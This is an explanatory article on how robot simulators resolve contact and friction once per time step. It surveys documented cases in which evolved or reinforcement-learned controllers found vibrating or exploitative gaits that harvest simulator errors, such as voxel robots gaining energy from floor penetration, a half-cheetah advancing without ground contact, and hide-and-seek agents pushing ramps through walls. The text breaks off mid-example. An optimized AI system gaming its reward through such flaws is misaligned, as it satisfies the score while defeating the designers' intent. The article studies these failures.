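# Gaits that vibrate to exploit how simulators resolve contact and friction once per step

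## How does a simulator decide, once per step, whether a foot sticks or slips?

In a chattering gait, a simulated robot or creature crosses the ground by oscillating rapidly, with little visible stepping. Such gaits appear when an optimizer, rather than an engineer, produces the controller that commands the joints. The optimizer may be an evolutionary algorithm, which varies the best of many candidates and keeps those that score well, or reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller (a *policy*) by trial and error to collect more reward. Both usually run their trials in a physics simulator, which computes how bodies move under gravity, motor torques and contact with the ground. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* that rewarding the standard humanoid model in the simulator MuJoCo for walking forward often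 makes it glide along while its joints oscillate at high frequency.

Some of this motion may be ordinary physics, since a real machine that vibrates can also wander across a floor. Some of it may arise because nearly all robot simulators calculate the force under each foot only once per short interval of simulated time, then apply that force until the interval ends. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of what happens inside an interval.

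### The time step and the control step

A simulator advances time in jumps. The length of one jump is the time step, written h, often between 1 and 10 milliseconds; the simulator Genesis defaults to 10. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) divides the work of a step in mainstream robot simulators into three stages. Collision detection finds which bodies touch or nearly touch and measures the gap between them. Contact resolution computes the forces there and the velocities that result. Time integration then moves the bodies. Most simulators use a scheme called semi-implicit Euler for this, as Beker, Geist and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026). It updates the velocity first and then moves each body at the new velocity for the whole step:

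new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

new position = old position + h × new velocity

A shorter time step makes a simulation more accurate and more stable, but slower. The *Computation* chapter of the MuJoCo simulator's documentation describes the time step as perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust. The simulation becomes unstable if the step is too long, but shortening it too far wastes computing time for no real gain in accuracy.

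The controller usually acts less often than the physics. The interval between two of its decisions is the control step, which equals one or several time steps; roboticists call the number of time steps per control step the *decimation*. Legged robots show why the two rates differ. A typical policy does not set motor torques. It issues a target angle a for each joint, and a simple joint controller turns the target into a torque:

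torque = k_p (a − θ) − k_d θ̇

Here θ is the joint's angle, θ̇ its angular velocity, and k_p and k_d are gains. The joint controller has to react fast, but the policy can run more slowly. Ha and colleagues give 50 Hz as an example rate for the targets and 1,000 Hz for the torques, and add that a policy that outputs torques directly has to run at something like the higher rate.

Recent set-ups follow this pattern. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), the policy runs at 50 Hz, while the joint controller and the simulation both run at 200 Hz. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a 20-millisecond control step for all its robots, divided into four 5-millisecond time steps for three of them and ten 2-millisecond time steps for the fourth. The joint targets stay fixed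 during each control step.

Fewer, longer steps take less computation, so engineers who train policies on thousands of simulated robots at once have a reason to choose the longest step that still works. *GS-Playground* (2026) presents a new simulator and compares it with the widely used Isaac Lab on a four-legged robot. Isaac Lab ran faster with a single physics step per decision, but the policy it trained never reached a competitive reward. The policy did reach a competitive reward when Isaac Lab used four steps per decision, and the new simulator achieved this with one.

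These rates limit how fast the policy's command and the foot's contact can oscillate. A policy can reverse its command at most once per control step, so a full cycle takes at least two control steps. With a control step of 20 milliseconds, the fastest oscillation it can command is 25 Hz. The contact under a foot can change at every time step, so with h = 5 milliseconds a foot can alternate between loaded and unloaded at 100 Hz. To reach 100 Hz, either the policy must act on every time step or the joint controller must oscillate by itself between the policy's updates.

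### The rules of contact, in words and per step

Rigid-body simulators start from two rules. Under the no-penetration rule, or Signorini condition, the ground can push a foot but never pull it, and it pushes only where the two touch. It doesn't push a foot that is moving up. Coulomb's law of friction limits the sideways force to the normal force (the part perpendicular to the surface) times a friction coefficient, μ. If the foot slides, friction equals that limit and points against the sliding. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) treats the direction as a separate principle, maximum dissipation, because some simulators enforce Coulomb's limit but not the exact direction.

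The forces that Coulomb's law allows, drawn as arrows from the point of contact, fill a cone around the perpendicular to the ground. This friction cone widens as the friction coefficient μ grows. A contact can be in one of three states: it can take off, with zero force; stick, with no sideways motion and a force anywhere in the cone; or slip, with a force on the cone's surface.

This is awkward to compute because the foot's position and velocity do not determine the force. Friction on a motionless foot can have any value from zero up to the limit, depending on what else pushes the leg. Le Lidec and colleagues picture both rules as infinitely steep graphs. The state of the contact also depends on the velocity after the step, which itself depends on the contact force, so a contact solver has to find force and velocity together.

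For one contact, in the notation of Beker and colleagues slightly simplified, the conditions are as follows.

v⁺ = v_free + G f h

0 ≤ gap/h + v_n⁺ ⊥ f_n ≥ 0

|f_t| ≤ μ f_n, with f_t directed against v_t⁺ and equal to μ f_n in size whenever v_t⁺ is not zero

In these lines, v⁺ is the velocity of the contact point at the end of the step, and v_free is the velocity it would have had without contact. The force f has a normal part f_n and a sideways part f_t, and the velocity splits in the same way. Most solvers compute the contact impulse f h, which is force multiplied by time, rather than the force. G measures how easily a push moves the contact point. For a single block pushed through its centre, G is one divided by the mass. For a robot, G depends on the whole body and its pose, and it links the contacts because a push on one foot moves the others.

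The sign ⊥ in the middle line denotes complementarity, which means that neither quantity may be negative and at least one must be zero. The left-hand quantity is the gap at the end of the step, divided by h. A foot therefore cannot finish the step below the surface, and it receives a force only if it finishes exactly on it. If the gap would not close within the step, the force stays at zero, as *The Maximum Dissipation Principle in Rigid-Body Dynamics with Purely Inelastic Impacts* (2017) explains for a scheme of the same type.

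A foot sometimes starts the step slightly below the surface. Taken literally, the middle line would then require the simulator to push it all the way out within one step, which Beker and colleagues warn can produce large corrective velocities and jitter. Simulators relax this requirement. Bullet and ODE, two long-established engines, let the user choose what fraction of the penetration to remove per step.

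### One block, two pushes

Suppose a 1 kg block rests on a level floor, with μ = 0.5 and h = 10 milliseconds. Without the floor, gravity would give the block a downward velocity of 0.098 m/s by the end of the step. The floor has to cancel this velocity, so the normal impulse is 0.098 N·s, equivalent to 9.8 N for 10 milliseconds. Friction can supply at most half as much, 0.049 N·s.

If a 4 N force now pushes the block sideways, it contributes an impulse of 0.04 N·s over the step, which would bring the block to 0.04 m/s without friction. Friction can supply up to 0.049 N·s, enough to cancel the push, so the block sticks and ends the step with zero sideways velocity.

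If the push is 6 N instead, it contributes 0.06 N·s over the step. Friction can cancel at most 0.049 N·s, so the remaining 0.011 N·s makes the block slip, and it ends the step at about 0.011 m/s. In textbook physics, the block would reach the same speed gradually and cover about 0.055 mm. The simulated block moves at its final speed for the whole step, so it covers 0.11 mm.

The calculation ignores what the contact did before. A block that slid in the last step and one that stuck face the same conditions with the same μ, and either can change state with no penalty or delay. Real surfaces don't switch so freely. Their friction comes from microscopic high points that, as Beker and colleagues describe, adhere, deform and interlock as the surfaces slide. Contact models reproduce the outcome of that process without simulating it.

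### What disappears inside a step

Each foot is thus either loaded or unloaded, and either stuck or slipping, for the full 10-millisecond step, and the model cannot represent a shorter event. *Hybrid iLQR Model Predictive Control for Contact Implicit Stabilization on Legged Robots* (2022) describes the same limit, noting that a time-stepping simulator can add or remove a contact at any step, but only once per step, and that it does not distinguish a steady force from a sudden blow because only the total impulse matters.

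As a calculated example, suppose a sideways push of 8 N acts on the block for half the step and then stops. The average force over the step is 4 N, so a simulator that receives only the average leaves the block where it is. A real block would start to slide during the push, stop about 3 milliseconds after the push ends, and finish 0.06 millimetres from where it started. If the push were repeated a hundred times a second, the real block would move 6 millimetres per second while the simulated one stayed still.

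A landing foot shows the opposite error, because friction acts on it too early. Suppose a 1 kg foot starts the step 1 millimetre above the floor, moving down at 0.5 m/s and sideways at 0.15 m/s, ignoring gravity. In reality it would fly for another 2 milliseconds and drift 0.3 millimetres sideways before hitting the floor. The per-step conditions require the foot to finish exactly on the surface, so its downward velocity drops to 0.1 m/s for the whole step. That takes a normal impulse of 0.4 N·s, which allows up to 0.2 N·s of friction, more than enough to cancel the sideways motion. The simulated foot therefore does not drift at all, even while it is still in the air, and the rest of the impact follows in the next step.

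Errors of this size hardly affect a robot that takes two steps a second. They could add up if a controller repeats the same error at every opportunity, always in the same direction, but the equations alone are not enough to establish that any particular gait does this.

Shorter steps reduce such errors for a given motion. Drumwright (2016) points out in *True Rigidity* that the scheme behind many simulators provably approaches the continuous-time solution as h goes to zero. But a controller that acts on every time step can shake twice as fast when h is halved, which changes the motion, so the proof does not settle how much a gait tuned to the new step could gain.

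Not every simulator resolves contact exactly once per step. MuJoCo formulates its contact forces in continuous time and offers a Runge–Kutta integrator, which evaluates the forces at several instants within a step, but it recommends a single-step integrator for most models. Other methods look for the moment of contact. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021) starts from a basic step that assumes no new contact begins partway through, then corrects it by finding the instant of each impact and handling that impact separately.

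### The families of contact solver

Robot simulators resolve contact and friction once per step for two practical reasons. First, Coulomb friction between perfectly rigid bodies is not well defined in continuous time. In some configurations the equations have no consistent solution, a problem known as Painlevé's paradox. According to MuJoCo's documentation, discrete-time methods are popular because of this difficulty. Second, Le Lidec and colleagues consider it computationally intractable to predict every collision in scenes as complex as those in robotics. Most modern robot simulators therefore step through time without finding the exact moment of each collision.

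Simulators still differ in how they treat the conditions above. The full set is hard to solve because it cannot be written as a convex optimization problem, which would have no false minima where a solver could get stuck. Simulators therefore either approximate the exact contact law or iterate toward a solution with no general guarantee of reaching it. The table relies mainly on the comparison by Beker and colleagues, who caution that every engine customizes its routine and that they assign each one to the nearest textbook formulation.

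| Family | How it treats the contact conditions | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| LCP and iterative | These solvers replace the round friction cone by a pyramid, which turns the conditions into a linear complementarity problem (LCP), or correct the contact forces in repeated passes, or do both. | Bullet, ODE, DART, PhysX and Isaac; RaiSim, Siconos, Simple and Kamino iterate with a round cone |
| Convex and regularized | These solvers alter the contact law so that each step becomes a convex problem, and most add some softness (regularization) to make the answer unique. | MuJoCo with its GPU versions MJX and MuJoCo Warp, Drake, Chrono |
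| Spring-damper | The force follows directly from how deep and how fast the foot sinks in, as if a stiff spring and a damper sat under it. | Mostly early robot simulators |
| Event-driven | The program locates each impact or stick-slip change in time and restarts the calculation there. | Mainly computational mechanics and research code |

Each of these shortcuts causes a different error. Approximating the friction cone with a pyramid makes friction depend on the direction of sliding, and stopping the solver before it converges leaves errors in the contact forces. Convex formulations let a sliding contact lift off the surface, and regularization lets a contact creep when it should stick.

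Spring-damper contact needs very small time steps when the springs are stiff enough to keep feet from visibly sinking into the floor. According to a survey by Ha and colleagues, later simulators switched to rigid contact for this reason. Compliant models have since come back into use for soft ground. The survey reports that a 2023 project used one to train a four-legged robot on simulated terrain ranging from beach sand to asphalt. For rigid bodies, event-driven methods are still less common, according to *FESD-J* (2023), which builds the detection of contact changes into the equations of an optimal-control method.

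## Which vibrating gaits have evolved or learned controllers produced?

Published accounts of vibrating gaits are scarce, partly because researchers treat such a gait as a bug, fix the simulator and publish the results of the rerun. Most of the detail on the early cases comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which contains 32 of the 90 first-hand stories of surprising results that researchers sent in when asked. Each story is a few paragraphs long at most. Those about vibrating gaits describe what the simulated creature did and report that its makers stopped the behavior, but they give no time steps or oscillation rates. The later cases come from papers on other subjects, which describe an odd gait in a few sentences.

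### Soft robots that drew energy from the floor

In the best-explained case, the floor caused the vibration. Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of small cubes, or voxels. Some voxels swell and shrink like muscle, while the rest are passive and either soft or stiff. They scored each robot by how far its centre of mass travelled in ten muscle cycles. Evolution chose only which voxels to include and the material of each. The muscles followed a rhythm that the experimenters had fixed, in one of two opposite phases.

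The robots moved in a simulator called VoxCad. Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, describe its physics. Each voxel is a point with mass, and elastic beams join it to its neighbours. The time step must be short enough for the fastest vibration that any beam can support, so the program looks for the longest step that satisfies

h < 1 / (2π ω_max), where ω_max = √(k/m)

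Here k is the stiffness of a beam, m is the lighter of the two masses it joins, and ω_max is the largest value for any beam in the body.

The floor in VoxCad behaves like a spring. Hiller and Lipson made it only as stiff as the voxel touching it, because a stiff spring requires short time steps. They accepted that voxels would sometimes sink deep into the floor, since the motion still looked right.

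According to Lehman and colleagues, Cheney's simulator used the number of voxels in a robot to estimate how short the time step had to be, and gave larger robots shorter steps. Evolution then produced robots of only a few voxels, which received long steps. Their lowest voxels sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the voxels upward to correct the overlap, which gave the robots energy that their muscles had not supplied. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

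A long step can create energy in this way. Suppose a voxel moving down at speed v reaches the floor just as a step of length h begins, with no gravity or damping. It has not sunk in yet, so the floor exerts no force during that step and the voxel sinks by v h. In the next step the floor pushes back with a force k v h, which changes the voxel's velocity by ω²h² × v, where ω = √(k/m).

At the limit that Hiller and Lipson set, ωh is about 0.16, so the change is 2.5 percent of v, and the floor slows the voxel over many steps and returns it at close to its original speed. If the step were ten times longer, the change would be 2.5 v. The voxel would arrive at speed v and leave only two steps later at about 1.5 v, with more than twice the kinetic energy.

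This explains the bouncing but not the sideways drift, which also depends on friction. Lehman and colleagues do not mention friction in this case. Hiller and Lipson describe a simple on-off rule for friction. At each step, the simulator checks whether the sideways force on a resting voxel exceeds the static friction limit, and the voxel stays stuck until it does. A stuck voxel can still rise, and once it has lifted off and no longer bears a load, it can move sideways. A bouncing robot would therefore free its feet repeatedly.

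Friction can also drop when a contact point breaks loose and starts to slide. *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019) used Voxelyze, the engine behind VoxCad, with a friction coefficient of 1 for sticking and 0.5 for sliding. It is unknown whether Cheney's vibrating robots gained anything from such a drop.

The vibration probably did not come from the muscles. *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) drove the muscles of similar robots at 4 Hz, and *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* used a time step of 0.000453 seconds. At those settings, one muscle cycle would last about 550 time steps. Unless Cheney's team used a much faster rhythm or a much longer time step, the muscles could not have been driven near the time-step rate, and evolution could only have selected bodies that vibrated because of their contact with the floor.

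Cheney's team made three changes. They increased the damping of voxels in contact with the ground, which removes the extra energy. They raised the minimum size of a robot, which rules out the bodies that received the longest time steps. They also adjusted the calculation of the time step so that voxels sank less deeply into the ground. Lehman and colleagues do not report the effect of each change alone, so it is unclear which mattered most.

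Cheney's team describes a time step that depends on the number of voxels, but the rule that Hiller and Lipson published for the simulator does not include that number. For a cube of side l, stiffness modulus E and density ρ, the beam stiffness is E l and the mass is ρ l³, so the natural frequency is ω = √(E/ρ)/l. Robots of ten and a thousand identical voxels would therefore get the same time step. Cheney's team may have used a different version of the code or added their own estimate. In both descriptions, the time step depends on the robot and the floor allows deep penetration, and the exploit needs both conditions.

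### Did the soft robots still vibrate after the repairs?

For their 2013 paper, Cheney and colleagues ran evolution 35 times in each setting, with 30 robots per generation for 1,000 generations, and sorted the resulting gaits into classes. Robots in one class, the "Jitter" or "Bouncer", have a long body, often made mainly of a single muscle material, and move forward by bouncing their back section up and down. The name "Jitter" hints at the exploit, but Cheney and colleagues do not mention the exploit or the repairs in the paper.

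The description fits ordinary bounding in time with the muscles. The robots in these runs could contain up to 1,000 voxels, and Cheney and colleagues depict the Jitter as a long creature rather than a cluster of a few cells. It never evolved in the baseline runs, where only distance counted. It appeared when they also penalized robots for muscle voxels, connections between voxels, or total voxels.

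The penalty for total voxels may have left some of the exploit in place, though nothing in the paper indicates that it did. Under this penalty, a robot that fills 400 of the 1,000 available places loses 40 percent of its score, so evolution favors smaller bodies, and shrinking the body is also how the earlier robots obtained their long time steps. Cheney and colleagues archived every evolved robot with the source code and settings, so rerunning the Jitter robots with a shorter time step could show whether any of the exploit remains.

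Later soft-robot researchers have sometimes prevented fast oscillation from the start. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) used Evolution Gym, a two-dimensional simulator in which a controller sets the target length of each muscle voxel. To avoid high-frequency motion, which might make the simulation unstable, the study consulted the controller only every fifth time step and repeated its last command in between. Such precautions also help explain why so few cases are published.

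### Short, rapid steps on two light robots

The case that most directly involves friction comes from reinforcement learning. Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021) trained simulated versions of two real robots, Bolt and Solo, in the Bullet simulator (*An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*). Bolt has two legs, weighs 1.3 kg and stands 35 cm high at the hip. Solo has four legs, weighs 2.2 kg and stands 24 cm high. Both are unusually light for the strength of their motors.

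The training algorithm was Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards a policy for success and for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. The policy set the joint torques directly, 200 times a second, so it could command an oscillation of up to 100 Hz. The joints could turn at no more than two revolutions per second, so at 100 Hz the foot of a straight leg on Bolt could sweep about 2 centimetres at most, a small distance for a step but ample for a shuffle.

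The policy received reward for as long as the robot stayed within set limits, regardless of distance, and received more when the motors used less torque and power. In the unguided version, the limits covered only forward speed and sideways position, so the robot could use any gait that held roughly the right speed (1.05 or 2.10 m/s for Bolt, 0.60 or 0.96 m/s for Solo). This kind of reward would favour any simulator error that let the robot move forward with less effort.

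Every unguided training run ended in an unnatural, irregular gait. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues attribute this to the simulation, which left out some of the physics of the motors and joints, such as joint friction and damping, and handled contact inaccurately, especially the transition from static to dynamic friction. They give a different explanation for the short, rapid steps. Both robots walked with their legs nearly straight, which reduces the torque needed to hold the body up, and the simulated legs lacked the muscle-like elasticity that would have let a bouncier gait use little energy. On this account, the reward produced the fast stepping, and friction errors contributed to the irregular gaits more generally.

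The standard per-step conditions use a single friction coefficient for both sticking and sliding. If the team used Bullet this way, friction did not drop when a foot began to slide, unlike in the Voxelyze settings above. The inaccuracy in the "transition" would then lie in the abrupt, once-per-step switch between the two states. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues' diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed, because they do not measure how often the feet switched, how far they slid or how fast the legs oscillated, and they do not repeat the training with a shorter time step or another contact solver.

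To obtain natural gaits, they made the body follow a simple model of running, the spring-loaded inverted pendulum. This model replaces the animal or robot with a single mass on a springy, massless leg. The researchers computed how such a mass would move at the desired speed and ended a training episode whenever the robot's centre of mass strayed too far from this path. The spring's stiffness followed from the robot's weight and hip height:

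k = 10.7 × m g / r₀

In this formula, m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and r₀ is the hip height. The factor 10.7 comes from measurements of running animals. For Bolt, the formula gives about 390 newtons per metre, and a 1.3 kg mass on such a spring would bounce at 2.8 Hz. The rate for Solo is 3.3 Hz. The guidance therefore requires a bounce far slower than the 100 Hz that the policy could command.

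The limits on vertical speed would also have excluded smooth gliding. In the example that Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues plot for Bolt at 2.10 m/s, the robot's vertical speed may differ from the model's by at most 37.5 percent of the range of the model's vertical speed over a cycle. A robot gliding at constant height has no vertical speed, so at some point in each cycle it would differ from the model by at least half of that range, which would end the episode.

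With this guidance, Solo trotted and Bolt ran, both with regular, coordinated steps. But the guidance restricts the body's motion and leaves the contact solver unchanged, so we can't tell from its success which fault the earlier gaits exploited. The researchers found the problem by watching the robots move, because it did not show in the scores. The unguided policies learned as quickly, balanced as well and used as little energy per distance as the guided ones, and in some respects did better.

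### Twitching limbs that needed no ground

Rapid motion can also produce false propulsion without friction. The oldest example is from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that generated their joint torques. When he selected creatures for swimming, some swam unrealistically fast by twitching small body parts. Lehman and colleagues trace this to the simulator's Euler integration, which worked for ordinary motion but accumulated errors during fast movements, giving the creatures energy they had not generated.

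Water resistance offers one way in which this could happen. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt Sims's experiment in 1999 and early 2000 with a drag force proportional to the square of a body part's speed. Write this force as c v² for a part of mass m. If the simulator holds it constant for a whole step, the speed at the end of the step is

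v_new = v − (c h / m) v²

Drag in real water can slow the part but never reverse it. In the formula, once c h v / m exceeds 2, the part moves backwards faster than it had moved forwards. Light, fast parts reach this threshold first, which fits the twitching of small body parts. This calculation is only an illustration, since Lehman and colleagues do not name the force that went wrong in Sims's simulator.

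Sims also found a genuine contact error, though it did not produce vibration. When he selected for jumping, creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, and the faulty collision response threw them into the air. After he fixed both errors, other ways of moving evolved.

Errors of this type do not always yield a gait, because an error helps a creature travel only if it adds some energy and leaves the body in one piece. For the rebuilt version, Taylor and Massey used a commercial physics engine, MathEngine, with a time step of 0.05 seconds, at least five times longer than is usual in robotics now. Some creatures evolved movements too forceful for a step of that length. The solver failed to find consistent forces, the integrator produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey tracked each creature's speed and the number of warnings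 from the engine, and stopped the trial when either got too high.

A more recent case resembles Sims's swimmers, although the simulation included a floor. In *DMAP*, Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis (2022) trained policies in PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet, to run as fast as possible with bodies whose proportions changed between episodes. One body was the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner common in reinforcement-learning tests. In the most varied setting, its limbs could be up to 50 percent thinner and shorter than normal. When the limbs were very light, the policy could move them so fast that the half-cheetah advanced without touching the ground, as if gravity did not apply.

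No arrangement of real limbs could do this in a vacuum, because the forces between parts of a body cancel out and cannot hold up its centre of mass or drive it forward. Without air forces or contact, the half-cheetah should have fallen, so the simulator must have made an error somewhere other than in the friction under its feet. Chiappa and colleagues do not identify the error or give the speed of the oscillation, but they report that 30 control steps took about half a second, so the policy could command at most about 30 oscillations per second.

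They prevented the length and thickness of the half-cheetah's limbs from shrinking by more than 30 percent, and the strange gait disappeared. For a solid limb of constant density, mass grows with length times thickness squared, and resistance to rotation grows with mass times length squared. A limb at half its normal length and thickness therefore has 1/32 of the normal resistance to rotation, while one at 70 percent of both has about 1/6. The same motor torque would accelerate the smallest permitted limb roughly five times less than before. Like the minimum body size for Cheney's robots, this limit kept evolution or training away from the fault without fixing it in the simulator.

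### Climbing a wall, and other doubtful cases

Lehman and colleagues also describe a wiggling gait from the development of NERO, a 2005 video game in which players trained robot soldiers that evolved while the game was running. Players could put walls around the robots to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots instead kept evolving a "wiggle" that let them walk straight up the vertical walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After they closed the loophole, the robots went around the walls.

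A real robot could not climb a smooth vertical wall this way. Friction can hold it up only while something presses it against the wall. If the robot only wriggles, the wall pushes it away at each contact, and it soon loses both the pressure and the friction. The game's physics was clearly wrong, but Lehman and colleagues do not explain the bug or say how fast the robots wriggled. Game engines often move characters by special rules instead of contact forces, so the fault may have had little to do with friction.

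A successor to their collection, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), describes two cases from the simulator MuJoCo that might seem related. In the first, teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek by reinforcement learning. The hiders found that they could push a ramp through a wall, out of the seekers' reach, by driving it into a corner at the right angle. This exploited errors in contact, but the hiders did it by pushing, not vibrating. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes by exploiting a flaw in how the agents moved themselves, since the game let them apply a force to themselves even when they were off the ground.

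In the second case, researchers searched for as many different gaits as possible for a humanoid robot, classifying them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. After they removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot's body drops too low, the robot fell over at once and propelled itself on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly ever touching the floor. Dharna and colleagues group this with exploits of the simulator, but sliding on the hips breaks no law of physics, and they do not report that the joints vibrated.

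The MuJoCo humanoid's gait in the survey by Ha and colleagues is closer to chattering, because its joints oscillate. It also glides, as the hip-sliding humanoid does, but gliding alone is weak evidence of the cause.

### How strong is the evidence in each case?

The table lists per-step contact resolution as the "shown" cause only where researchers traced the gait to it and changed that part of the simulation. It omits the Jitter robots, the hide-and-seek agents and the hip-sliding humanoid because nobody has reported unphysical vibration in any of them.

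| Case | Simulator and optimizer | Oscillation rate | Is per-step contact or friction resolution the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheney's drifting soft robots | VoxCad, evolution | Unknown | Shown for contact: the floor pushed out voxels that had sunk in during long steps. The role of friction is unknown. |
| Bolt and Solo, as trained by Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues | Bullet, Soft Actor-Critic | Unknown; the policy could command up to 100 Hz | Suspected: the researchers name the static-to-dynamic friction transition among several faults. |
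| Gliding humanoid in the survey by Ha and colleagues | MuJoCo, reinforcement learning | High, exact rate unknown | Open: a real body might also glide by vibrating. |
| Wall-climbing NERO robots | Torque, evolution | Unknown | Suspected at most: the cause was an engine bug of unknown type. |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | Sims's own simulator, evolution | Unknown | Not the cause: the energy came from integration errors, with no ground involved. |
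| Light-limbed half-cheetah of Chiappa and colleagues | PyBullet, Soft Actor-Critic | Unknown; the policy could command up to about 30 Hz | Not ground friction: the body advanced without touching the floor. The actual error is unknown. |

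## How can shaking carry a body forward, and when is that real physics?

Real machines can travel by vibrating. A toothbrush head with a phone's vibration motor on top will run across a table, and engineers build robots on the same principle. The gliding MuJoCo humanoid might therefore be using ordinary friction.

Shaking can carry a body forward only if something makes the foot's forward and backward strokes unequal. A foot that moves back and forth ends each cycle where it started relative to the body, so if the floor resisted both strokes equally, the pushes would cancel. In *Passive Vibration-Driven Locomotion*, Zigelman, Israel and colleagues (2026) modelled a capsule that meets twice as much resistance moving backward as forward, so an internal pendulum swinging to and fro makes it drift forward. On a flat floor with the same friction coefficient in every direction, the difference between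 strokes has to come from the load on the foot or from their timing.

### Moving the foot forward while it carries little load

Giomi, Hawley-Weld and Mahadevan (2013), in *Swarming, swirling and stasis in sequestered bristle-bots*, built toothbrush robots that weigh 15.5 g and stand on slanted nylon bristles 5 mm long. A motor spins an off-centre weight 150 times a second. As the weight swings down, it presses the robot onto the floor, and friction holds the bristles in place while they bend and push the body forward. As the weight swings up, the load falls and friction no longer holds the bristles, so they straighten and slip forward.

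The load on these bristles varies widely. Giomi and colleagues give a mass of 0.5 g. If this is the off-centre mass, which sits 0.8 mm from the axle, the motor's force peaks at about 0.36 N, more than twice the robot's weight of 0.15 N. At full speed, the bristles should then leave the floor for part of every turn. Their formula for the robot's step length no longer applies once this happens.

Cicconofri and DeSimone (2014), in *Motility of a Model Bristle-Bot*, found a compact expression for the speed of a similar robot whose feet stay on the floor:

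mean speed = − average(N × v_osc) / average(N)

N is the normal force, and v_osc is the foot's velocity relative to the robot's mean motion. Over a cycle, v_osc averages to zero, but the product of N and v_osc can have a nonzero average. For example, if a foot moves backward at 10 cm/s for half of each cycle while carrying 1.5 times the robot's weight, then forward at 10 cm/s for the other half while carrying half the weight, the formula gives a forward speed of 5 cm/s. With a constant load, it would give zero.

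The direction of travel depends on whether the load is heavy during the backward or the forward stroke, and this can change with frequency. *The inversion of motion of bristle bots* (Cicconofri, Becker and colleagues, 2017) describes a 10.5 g robot with paper-strip legs on a plate that shook vertically, gently enough for the legs to keep touching it. The robot moved one way below 10 Hz and the other way above 18 Hz. The predicted reversal frequency was 14 Hz, which depends on the robot's mass and the length, angle and stiffness of its legs.

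Much smaller robots also reverse direction when the vibration frequency changes. In *On the Forward and Backward Motion of Milli-Bristle-Bots*, Kim, Hao and colleagues (2020) printed robots weighing 0.27 g, with twelve legs 2.7 mm long. The robots ran fastest forward at 27 or 31 kHz, depending on the angle of the legs, and backward at 70 or 75 kHz. These frequencies are far higher than 100 Hz, a rate that sounds suspicious in a simulated walker.

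### Pushing slowly and returning fast

A foot can also move forward under constant load. *Piezoelectric Inertia Motors* (Hunstig, 2017) reviews stick-slip drives, which use a piezoelectric element, a ceramic that changes length when a voltage is applied. The element moves a rod slowly in one direction, and a mass resting on it sticks and rides along. Then the element jerks the rod back. Friction is too weak to accelerate the mass that quickly, so the rod slips underneath it. A ceramic 10 mm long changes length by at most about 20 micrometres, but repeating the cycle moves the mass farther. Among the commercial drives in the survey, the fastest reached 70 mm/s and the strongest pushed with 22 N, though most stayed below 20 mm/s and 10 N.

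During the jerk, friction drags the mass back a little, and it drags a light mass back farthest. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a rotating drive in *Coupled Effects of the Mover Mass on Stepping Characteristics*. When they raised the mass of the moving part from 11 to 35 g, the largest average step grew from 1.25 to 2.23 milliradians.

Both ways of moving follow from a rule that Shah and Gravish (2025) tested in *Active contacts control sliding friction*, using a carousel on ten motor-driven wheels. The wheels can turn at different speeds, so most of them slip. Under Coulomb's law, the force from a slipping wheel depends on the direction of the slip but not on its speed. The carousel therefore settles at the median wheel speed, where as many wheels push forward as backward. In 739 trials with random wheel speeds, the carousel's speed closely matched this median. For wheels that carry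 different loads, Shah and Gravish propose a weighted median.

The same balance applies to a single foot over time if the body is heavy enough to keep a nearly constant speed. The body's speed then settles at the load-weighted median of the foot's backward speed relative to the body. In the example above, the backward stroke carries three quarters of the total load, so the body travels at the full 10 cm/s and the foot sticks during the push. Cicconofri and DeSimone get the lower figure of 5 cm/s because their friction force grows with sliding speed, which turns the median into a mean.

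A stick-slip stroke shows the difference more clearly. Suppose a foot under constant load moves backward at 2 cm/s 80 percent of the time and returns at 8 cm/s the other 20 percent. Its mean velocity is zero, but its median backward velocity is 2 cm/s, so under Coulomb friction the body advances at 2 cm/s. A robot simulator that applies Coulomb's law correctly should reproduce this motion.

Shaking can also make a body slide more easily without driving it anywhere. Shah and Gravish ran five wheels at 0.35 m/s in one direction and five in the other, and the friction forces cancelled as long as the carousel moved slower than that. The effective friction coefficient fell by 91 ± 4 percent, although every wheel still rubbed against the floor. The wheels turned steadily instead of vibrating, but a foot that shakes symmetrically under constant load should have a similar effect when averaged over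 a cycle. A humanoid with rapidly oscillating feet could then coast a long way after a single push. Nobody has published the foot speeds and loads needed to check whether the gliding MuJoCo humanoid does this.

Kim and colleagues point out that the foot of a steadily moving robot cannot slide forward throughout the cycle, because friction would then always act backward and slow the robot down. At some point, the loaded foot has to stand still or slide backward. If it never does, and the robot still keeps its speed on a level floor with equal friction in all directions, something other than Coulomb friction must be pushing it forward.

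### A gait that lasts two time steps

A calculated example, not a published case, can show how little visible movement such a gait would need in a simulator. Suppose a robot of mass m has very light legs, the time step h is 5 milliseconds, and the controller can change its command at every step. In one step, the legs push down so that the feet receive a normal impulse of 2mgh, twice what is needed to support the robot for that step. In the next step, the legs pull up just enough that the feet carry no load.

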